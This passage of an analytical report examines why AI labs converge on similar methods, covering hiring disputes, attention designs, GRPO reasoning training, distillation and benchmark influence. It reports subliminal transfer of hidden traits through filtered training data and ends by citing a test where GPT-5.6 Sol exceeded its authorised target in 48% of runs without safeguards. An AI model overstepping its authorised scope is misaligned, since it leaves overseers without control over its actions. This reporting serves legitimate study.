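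Anyone studying convergence has a similar problem, since two labs may share a technique simply because it works. Shared bugs or arbitrary choices are better evidence of copying, because a team working alone would have no reason to make the same ones. Development speed is a weaker sign of copying in AI than in self-driving cars, since all the labs release new capabilities often.

### Apple v. OpenAI

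On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district. Its allegations are more direct than xAI's. Apple claims that Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple employee of 24 years, told Apple employees interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. It also alleges that the engineer Chang Liu kept his Apple laptop and used it to download confidential documents after leaving for OpenAI. If Apple proves these claims, OpenAI did more than passively receive information.

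Apple also says in the suit that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is not illegal in California, but that it would be a problem if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) denies having or wanting any of Apple's secrets, and has asked the court to dismiss the case. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using the disputed information, as Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that contained its secrets a "huge ask". Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen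 Apple Trade Secrets* that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Later that month, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over more details about its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

OpenAI has made similar accusations in return. It says a former employee, who had come from Apple and later returned there, sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Supplier Access, Employee and Trade-Secret Claims Against Apple* (2026) reports that they accuse Apple of taking OpenAI's secrets, pressuring hardware suppliers and discouraging its own workers from joining rivals.

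The dispute concerns consumer devices, so it is not evidence about how labs train models. But if Apple wins, labs may become more careful about what they ask in interviews, and a court may clarify where ordinary recruitment ends. Apple has an easier task than xAI would have had, because a stolen hardware design might be recognisable in the finished product, while a stolen training recipe probably would not be.

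### A lab that hires from elsewhere

If the labs were similar mainly because staff move between them, a lab that exchanged few people with the others should have noticeably different methods. DeepSeek is a rough test of this, since Kahn and Goldman note that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete with American labs for the same researchers.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The data came from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records each author's institution. Of 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. The 49 were spread over 65 American institutions,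 many of them universities, so few can have trained at a frontier lab.

In an update covering seven papers, the Hoover Institution (2026) found much the same. Of 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. But only ten of the 31 core team members, who worked on all seven papers, had done so, which means up to 21 may have had experience abroad. The overall figure could understate the importance of a few well-placed people.

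Some of the records also look doubtful. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek authors with current posts at Boston Children's Hospital and other medical organisations, which are unlikely employers for people building language models. OpenAlex may have merged different people who share a name. If so, DeepSeek's ties to America are probably weaker than the figures suggest. The figures could also understate those ties, since a catalogue of publications would miss anyone who worked at an American company without publishing.

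Despite this separation, DeepSeek's methods are broadly like everyone else's, and in January 2025 it released a reasoning model, R1, a few months after OpenAI's o1. So a lab can arrive at the same general approach without a steady exchange of staff. This doesn't favour the common-problem explanation over other kinds of contact, because DeepSeek's researchers could read American papers and use American products, and American labs could read the techniques DeepSeek published.

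Hiring from a rival may still have an effect. A newcomer might save a lab several months of failed experiments, or pass on details too small for outsiders to notice. DeepSeek might have arrived at similar methods sooner with a few people from OpenAI. But banning moves between the American labs would probably not be enough to make their methods diverge, since DeepSeek came to resemble them without hiring many of their people.

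## How long a method stays in the lab that found it

DeepSeek came to resemble the American labs without hiring many of their people, so methods must also spread in ways other than hiring. In the two cases documented well enough to trace, a secret method spread faster than a published one. DeepSeek published a way of saving memory in 2024 and released models that used it, but the method took 14 months to appear in another lab's flagship model. OpenAI kept the training behind its first reasoning model secret, yet rivals matched the method within about four months.

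### What open-weight models have in common

Sebastian Raschka draws the architectures of open-weight models as developers release them. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) remarked on how similar recent models still are to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nearly all are Transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer consists mainly of an attention step, in which each token draws on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Most developers have replaced the same few parts of GPT-2, such as the way the model keeps track of word order.

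The biggest change they share is the mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward step into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, has 256 experts in most layers. A small router picks eight for each token, and one more is always on. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so it can store a lot of knowledge without being slow to run. DeepSeek didn't invent the idea. Since V3 came out, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI have all released open-weight models that use it.

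Some similarities are too exact to be a coincidence. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 is basically DeepSeek V3 with more experts and fewer attention heads. Both models have 61 layers, and nothing about language makes 61 the right number, so the match suggests copying. Mistral, a French company, used DeepSeek V3's architecture for Mistral Large 3, but with half as many experts, each twice as large. Mistral Large 3 uses Mistral's own way of splitting text into tokens, so the company probably copied only the design and trained the model from scratch.

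Developers still disagree about many model design choices. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 24 wide layers, while a Qwen3 model of similar size from Alibaba has 48 narrow ones. Alibaba dropped the always-on expert in Qwen3 and brought it back in Qwen3-Next a few months later.

The largest disagreements are about attention. In June 2025, MiniMax released a model with linear attention, a variant whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in its next model because linear attention was less accurate in reasoning and long conversations. In October, Moonshot released a model with linear attention anyway. That two competent teams reached opposite answers counts against the view that the problem dictates the solution. Such differences may matter little, though. As Raschka points out, developers also use different data and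 training techniques, so it is hard to tell how much any one part of an architecture contributes.

### DeepSeek's attention and who adopted it

Attention takes a lot of memory. For every token it has read, a model stores a key and a value in each layer, both of which are lists of numbers. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information passed on to them. DeepSeek V3 has 128 attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel, each with its own 128-number key and 128-number value. The ordinary method would therefore store 128 × (128 + 128) = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

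Most developers reduce this with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. DeepSeek instead uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into a single short list and expands it when the model needs it. The list has 576 numbers, 57 times fewer than 32,768.

Tencent has used both approaches. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, its April 2026 model used grouped-query attention and stored 320 kilobytes per token. Its August successor used DeepSeek's compression and stored 93 kilobytes per token. For a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest the April model accepts, the storage needed falls from 80 gigabytes to about 23.

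Compression saves memory, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. DeepSeek addressed this with a separate method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in version 3.2, which it announced in September 2025. A small network called the indexer first scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a text of about a million tokens, that is about one in 512. The indexer still processes the whole text, but its comparisons take much less computation.

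For each of four other developers, the table lists the first of its flagship models to use each method and the time since DeepSeek made the method public (May 2024 for compression, September 2025 for sparse attention).

| Developer | Compressed attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Moonshot** | Kimi K2, July 2025 (14 months) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (13 months) |
| **Mistral** | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 (19 months) | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 (13 months) |
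| **Z.ai** | GLM-5, February 2026 (21 months) | GLM-5, February 2026 (4 months) |
| **Tencent** | Hy4-preview, August 2026 (28 months) | Hy4-preview, August 2026 (11 months) |

DeepSeek's 2024 paper already included experiments in which compressed attention did better than both ordinary and grouped attention, but this apparently didn't persuade other labs. Raschka notes that DeepSeek V3 became widely known only after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. Kimi K2 followed six months later. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea that organisations that can't tell what works copy whoever is visibly successful. By the time DeepSeek announced sparse attention, other labs were presumably watching the company closely.

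A lab can also adopt a method quickly once it decides to. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with compressed attention in 24 of its layers. Moonshot converted those layers to sparse attention in later training and released the result 100 days after the original.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 models. Of these, 36 use compressed attention, and 30 of the 36 come from developers other than DeepSeek. Fourteen models use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and 13 of them come from other developers. These counts don't measure market share, because Raschka chooses which models to include and often counts several versions of the same one.

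Ideas also spread from labs other than DeepSeek. In June 2026, Z.ai reduced the compute needed for sparse attention by reusing the indexer's choices in the next three layers. Tencent had a similar feature in August and Mistral in October. Z.ai used Moonshot's version of linear attention in a model it released in August, ten months after Moonshot first used it. DeepSeek had moved to a newer attention design in April, while most of the labs in the table were still adopting the old one.

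In Raschka's count, none of the large models that American labs designed themselves uses compressed attention. Meta, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab combine grouped-query attention with sliding windows, so most layers attend only to the most recent stretch of text. In Meta's Muse Spark Open, 46 of the 62 layers work this way. Raschka puts its memory use at 248 kilobytes per token, but a layer with a window can discard old tokens. If every layer stores the same amount, memory keeps growing only in the other 16 layers, by about 64 kilobytes per token, which is less than Tencent's 93. So there are at least two good solutions to the memory problem, and American and Chinese labs have mostly settled on different ones, even though both are public.

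### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Those American models all have public weights. The companies with the strongest models say little about how they build them, so the best clues come from the little that closed labs have published.

In 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its main commercial model the year before. Raschka found its design fairly standard. It had eight large experts, an arrangement that was already becoming less common, and a module that worked much like DeepSeek's always-on expert. OpenAI's gpt-oss is weaker evidence about commercial models, because OpenAI probably designed it for open release instead of copying one. It also consists mostly of familiar parts, but has one unusual feature that Raschka hadn't seen since GPT-2.

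Closed models probably also use mixtures of experts and some memory-saving form of attention, since every lab pays for memory and its prices partly reflect that cost. But outsiders can't tell which form of attention a lab uses, so they wouldn't know whether Anthropic adopted DeepSeek's compression the month it appeared or never did. Raschka thinks much of the "secret sauce" is now in training and in how models use computing power while they answer, which an architecture diagram would not show.

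### How reasoning training spread

OpenAI's reasoning work is the best-known example of such a secret. Rumours about a project called Q* were circulating by November 2023, and OpenAI released the resulting model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Shlegeris counts this as ten months of secrecy. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method, which would mean it had a bigger lead than it realised.

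When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among other factors.

DeepSeek did publish its algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. As in other reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times and a grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group to get the answer's advantage:

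advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The sign of the advantage decides whether the software makes the answer's tokens more or less likely, and its size decides by how much.

In the earlier example, the model gets a problem right in four of sixteen attempts, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would be about 3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all sixteen attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Labs therefore need questions that their model can solve some of the time.

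GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one step. For each token, let ρ be the probability the adjusted model gives it, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. With A as the advantage, the software tries to increase the smaller of

ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A

where clip(ρ) is ρ held between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still brings no further gain. Without a limit like this, a few lucky answers could pull the model too far in one direction.

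The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. It needs less computing power mainly because it doesn't train that second model, which matters to a lab that is short of chips.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues), a paper on mathematical reasoning, described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. So DeepSeek can't have got the algorithm from that release, though it may have learned from o1 how much the approach could achieve when pushed further. In one experiment for R1, DeepSeek trained V3 using automatic checks of its answers, without worked examples of reasoning. The model's success rate on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

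DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and Google released an experimental reasoning version of Gemini in December. DeepSeek's full model, R1, came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview. xAI and Anthropic followed in February with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI newsletter Interconnects credits DeepSeek with adopting reasoning models faster than many American companies.

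Release dates can make labs look slower than they were. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, though it did not release one until more than five months later. If the rumour is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed.

This gives some support to the common-problem explanation. The ingredients were public or in use at several labs before o1, and Moonshot published its Kimi k1.5 paper, on reinforcement learning for reasoning, on the same day as DeepSeek published its R1 paper, so neither lab can have copied the other's finished paper. But both had seen o1, which may have strongly influenced their timing. Nobody knows whether they would have put as much effort into reasoning by early 2025 if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself for another year.

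Reasoning also spread faster than compressed attention because anyone could see its benefit. o1 scored far higher than earlier models in mathematics and programming. Compressed attention makes a model cheaper to run, but users hardly notice this, and rivals could cut their costs in other ways.

### Four routes for imitation

A lab can learn from a rival's papers, inspect its open weights, react to the news that something is possible, or train on the outputs of its models.

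A good paper gives the most complete information, sometimes including what failed. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek described two approaches that had not worked for it: using a separate model to grade every step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible steps. Any competitor could learn this for free, without hiring anyone from DeepSeek.

Open weights reveal the architecture even when there is no paper. Mistral did not publish a technical report for Mistral Large 3, but Raschka could identify DeepSeek's design from the files. But weights don't show why a developer made a choice. When Raschka wondered why Qwen3 had no always-on expert, one of its developers, Junyang Lin, replied that the team hadn't found a significant enough improvement from adding one and was worried about making the model efficient to run, but that there was "no straight answer". A lab that copies such a design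 also copies decisions its developers were unsure about. The weights also reveal little about the training data, which open-weight developers usually keep secret.

The "four minute mile" effect, in which knowing that something can be done is enough for others to do it, also applies beyond reasoning models. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design, yet a small academic team worked out the missing details itself and built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. With perhaps half the computing power, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

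### Distillation

Distillation requires the least understanding, because a lab only has to collect a stronger model's answers and train on them.

The amount of text can be small. For R1, DeepSeek made 800,000 examples that other models could learn from. Epoch AI estimates that these contain roughly 4 billion tokens, at about 5,000 tokens each, while a large pretraining run uses trillions. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.6% on AIME after DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a small model can't learn everything from those outputs.

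Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and alleged that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with it. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, based on a guess by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert of 10,000 tokens per exchange. That would be 25 times as much text as in the R1 example, but both the number of exchanges and their length are uncertain.

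Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. The savings vary enormously between benchmarks, and distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse on everything else. A lab also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning if it wants its model to reason well in many situations. The leading labs can also keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers.

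It is hard to prove whose outputs a lab used. One technique compares which words and phrases a model uses unusually often. By that measure, DeepSeek seems to have switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how strong this evidence is. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Labs everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. The American companies object to customers using their models to build competing ones, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. One US official told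 Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimate.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's quirks. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the new model named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models.

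Cloud, Le and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the two models start with the same parameters and the teacher then changes slightly, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any text, even text unrelated to the trait, will also move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. If the models start with different parameters, the same step can move the student in an unrelated direction.

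A lab that trains its own base model on Claude's answers should therefore learn what is visible in them, such as style, facts and mistakes, but probably not a trait hidden in lists of numbers. The risk of picking up a hidden trait is greater when several companies start from the same open weights. Raschka's gallery includes a model that Nous Research made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one that the company Fireworks made from Kimi K3. If another company also started from Kimi K3 and trained on the outputs of Fireworks' model, its model could pick up a hidden trait even if those outputs were carefully filtered.

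### Holding papers back

Some labs have started to publish less or to publish later. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish.

The two cases suggest an embargo would work better for some methods than for others. A six-month embargo would not have protected o1 once it was on sale, because DeepSeek needed only 130 days. An embargo should do more for a method that users can't see in the product, such as a better way to mix training data. Even then, the method can leak in other ways, or other labs can find it themselves. For example, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them.

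Competition has the opposite effect because it makes labs release finished models sooner. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris doubts that it could wait that long now. He expects this to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its own AI speeds up its research. That company could keep its best models for internal use, and its rivals would no longer even find out what was possible.

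### How long the lag is

Shlegeris guesses that working inside a lab is like seeing 2.5 months ahead, which is close to the median view of the lab employees he asked. This is the only estimate here that directly concerns information. It covers the value of everything an employee learns that helps make AI safe, such as how labs train a model's character and how they react to signs of trouble. He considers algorithms and architectures the least important part, so the figure doesn't measure how long a training method takes to spread. He also already hears a lot of gossip, so an outsider with fewer friends in the labs would be further behind.

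Other estimates compare models' scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days before the release of a model's weights a closed model on public sale first scored as well or better. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the best open-weight score was 93 days behind, only because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

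Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, measured on its own index of many benchmarks. After the release of Kimi K3, Interconnects put the gap at three to five months. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in that field, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

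The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, deliberately or not, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

None of these figures directly measures how fast methods spread. A lab can know what its rivals do and still be behind because it has fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Testing and training also take time. If a lab learns a rival's method on the day the rival releases a model, tests it for a month and then trains a new model for three, its model will come out four months after the rival's.

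Other errors make the lag look too short. A lab can raise its model's scores by distilling a rival's model without learning anything about how the rival trained it. The leading labs may also have reached the same scores months earlier with models they hadn't released, as OpenAI did with o1.

The lab with the better scores isn't always the first to find a method. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lab was 64 days behind Anthropic in capability, by Raschka's measure, and 13 months behind DeepSeek in adopting sparse attention. Yet the model scored higher than any DeepSeek had released.

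## How shared benchmarks and data suppliers steer research

Most of the lags described above are gaps in benchmark scores. Labs also use these scores to decide what to work on, so the tests may help make the labs alike. Two labs that never exchange staff or read each other's papers could still drift towards the same methods if both want to do well on the same tests. Buying training tasks from the same companies could have a similar effect.

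### How a score becomes a target

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a traditional benchmark has four parts: something to predict, a standard dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. Frontier labs mostly choose their own training data, so they share only the test questions, the scoring rule and the leaderboard. Researchers can still use these to compare methods that otherwise have little in common, and can quickly agree on which of two architectures scored higher even when they disagree about which is more promising.

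The scores also influence people outside the labs. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, used the model's benchmark results to predict that it would become the top open-weight model. At that point, the weights were still a week and a half from being available to download. Customers and investors who don't have time to test a dozen models can look at who ranks highest.

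Labs use benchmark scores to help decide which experiments get more staff and computing power. Suppose a lab is comparing two training methods. Method A scores 50 on a benchmark and would gain 2 points with each month of work. Method B scores 40 but would gain 4 points a month. After ten months of work on each, A would reach 70 and B would reach 80. But if the lab gives all its resources to whichever method is ahead, it will work only on A.

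This is a reasonable decision for a lab that doesn't know how fast each method will improve. But five labs using the same test would probably all drop B. If they used different tests, B might do well on one of them, and at least one lab might keep working on it.

### How AI research narrowed

Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace the importance of benchmarks to the 1980s in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). Before then, researchers and their funders treated AI as a basic science, in which scientists explored freely and judged each other's work. When this produced less than hoped, much of the funding disappeared. The US government then steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* explains that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had enough money and authority to make this approach the norm.

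Something similar happened in universities. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online. Researchers could download the same data and rank their algorithms by accuracy on examples set aside for testing.

Koch and Peterson think benchmarks helped the field grow, because newcomers could see what to work on and everyone could see when they had succeeded. But they think benchmarks also made researchers cautious. If only a record score leads to a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that quotes this passage, lists several methods that faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Koch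 and Peterson attribute this decline partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy alone. Such benchmarks favor deep learning because its scores reliably rise when researchers add data and computing power.

The older methods were probably worse at predicting text and recognising images, and a supporter of the common-problem view could reply that this is why they faded. Koch and Peterson's argument is more convincing for qualities that the tests didn't measure, such as how much energy a method uses and whether anyone can explain its decisions. Being better in those respects would have done little to raise a method's position on a leaderboard.

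*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), an earlier paper by Koch, Denton and colleagues, examined which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on the same task increasingly used the same few datasets, often ones made for a different task. Datasets from just 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Frontier labs now change tests much faster. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Once several models score that high, labs need a new test to tell which is best. They are therefore less likely than earlier researchers to spend a decade on one dataset, but they may still all move to the same new test.

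The choice of test can also determine which method appears best. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* that choosing a different selection of commonly used tasks could significantly change algorithms' relative performance. They warned that this could bias progress, because every benchmark reflects someone's opinion about what matters.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra overall. Fable also leads in physics reasoning and factual knowledge, but Astra leads in scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes, and robotics, where it scored 79 to Fable's 75. An index made up of only those three tests would rank Astra above Fable.

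### Which tests the labs share

Labs choose which results to emphasise when they launch a model. The table lists tests that featured in four launches in 2026. Labs usually report many more results than these (Moonshot's chart for Kimi K3.1 Pro covers 14), so the tests they use probably overlap more than the table shows.

| Test | What it covers | Launches that featured it |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1** | Planning, running and checking a scientific investigation | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
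| **Terminal-Bench 4.0** | Realistic coding-agent tasks on a command line | GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| **Agents' Last Exam** | Professional work in several steps | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| **AutomationBench** | Professional work | GPT-6 Astra |
| **Harvey LAB-AA v1.1** | Legal assignments | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| **Vals Science Index** | Interpreting biological data and running simulated experiments | GPT-6.2 Astra |
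| **Kimi Code Bench 3.0** | Long coding projects | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Marketing gives the labs a reason to use the same tests, because a company that wants to show its model is better than a rival's needs scores for both on the same test. On the Kimi website, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Vellum, a software company, reviewed OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's biggest lead in professional work was on AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4% to Claude Fable 5.1's 31.4%. Moonshot's own Kimi Code Bench is less useful for marketing because customers have no reason to know what a good score on it is.

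Outsiders would still compare labs on the same tests even if every lab featured different ones. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi models on one index. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a version of the index that combined ten tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, an adaptation of AutomationBench, and a version of GDPval, a set of workplace tasks that OpenAI created. OpenAI's idea of useful work therefore influences how the public judges its rivals.

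Customers also influence research. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports results on a legal test from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and a coding test from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Both companies build products on AI models, and by publishing a test they can tell all the labs at once what they want the next model to do better.

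Some of the improvements labs advertise may be smaller than they appear. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. Vellum gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on the same test for each model in Anthropic's table. If OpenAI's scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the difference between two models has a standard error √2 times as large, or 5 to 6.4 points, so the 9-point gain is less than two standard errors. The true uncertainty could be lower, because both models attempted the same tasks. But a lab that chose between two training methods based on a 3-point difference could easily pick the wrong one.

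*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine-learning research should focus on ideas instead of scores, points out that the random starting values used in training can change a model's score by more than the gains researchers report. If every lab adopts the method with the highest published score, they may all converge on one that scored well by chance.

### Private attempts at a public leaderboard

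Chatbot Arena works differently from a fixed test. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with games. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

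*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that companies could test several private versions of a model at once without publishing all the results. It counted 43 private versions from Meta, including 16 on the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. It also noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both reached the top on the same day in March 2025. In the paper's simulations, testing many versions in parallel could cause such rapid changes of leader.

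Some of the benefit of testing many versions is luck. Suppose a company tests 27 versions that are all equally good, and each version's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated one will score about 20 points too high on average, an advantage that a company testing only one version doesn't get.

The site's operators replied that they had openly described this kind of testing since 2024 and that any company could use it. They also argued that a model keeps collecting votes after release, so any lucky advantage should soon disappear. That answers the statistical problem well, but a company that tests 27 versions also learns what voters like, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

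A few weeks earlier, Meta had advertised Llama 4 with the Arena score of an experimental version it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were updating their rules.

Arena voters could push every lab in the same direction because they judge all the models by the same tastes. They tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and in 2024 the operators introduced a way to adjust the ratings for this. Private testing makes the pressure stronger, since a company can keep revising its model until voters prefer it. This pressure would mostly affect the style of the answers, and it gives a lab little reason to change its architecture.

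### The case for common tests

Benchmarks sometimes favour alternatives to the established method. Deep learning was unpopular until 2012, when a neural network won the annual ImageNet image-recognition competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best team. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and doubts that the field would have embraced it so soon without a striking result on a test that everyone understood.

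This is probably the best argument against Koch and Peterson. A small team with an unfashionable idea can use a common test to prove that the idea works, and without one the team would have to rely on its reputation. But the same test then helped deep learning displace almost everything else. Deep learning was also ready to win, and the test would not have helped a promising method that still needed several years of work.

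Common tests also make it harder to exaggerate results. Max Welling, another of the researchers interviewed, thinks solid benchmarking is key to "keeping us honest". In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that a model must work out without instructions. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that OpenAI had used its own harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages things like its tools and memory. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model scored 62.7%.

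OpenAI's higher score indicates what the model can do with software designed for it, which is how many customers will use it. But a reader who saw only that score might think the model itself had mastered the games. The common harness made it possible to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

The alternative is for each lab to report results from its own tests or list its achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins by reporting that the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These achievements are arguably more impressive than a high score, but they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could have done the same.

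Safety results are also hard to compare across labs. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results help compare the two OpenAI models, but a customer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would need results for Claude from the same test.

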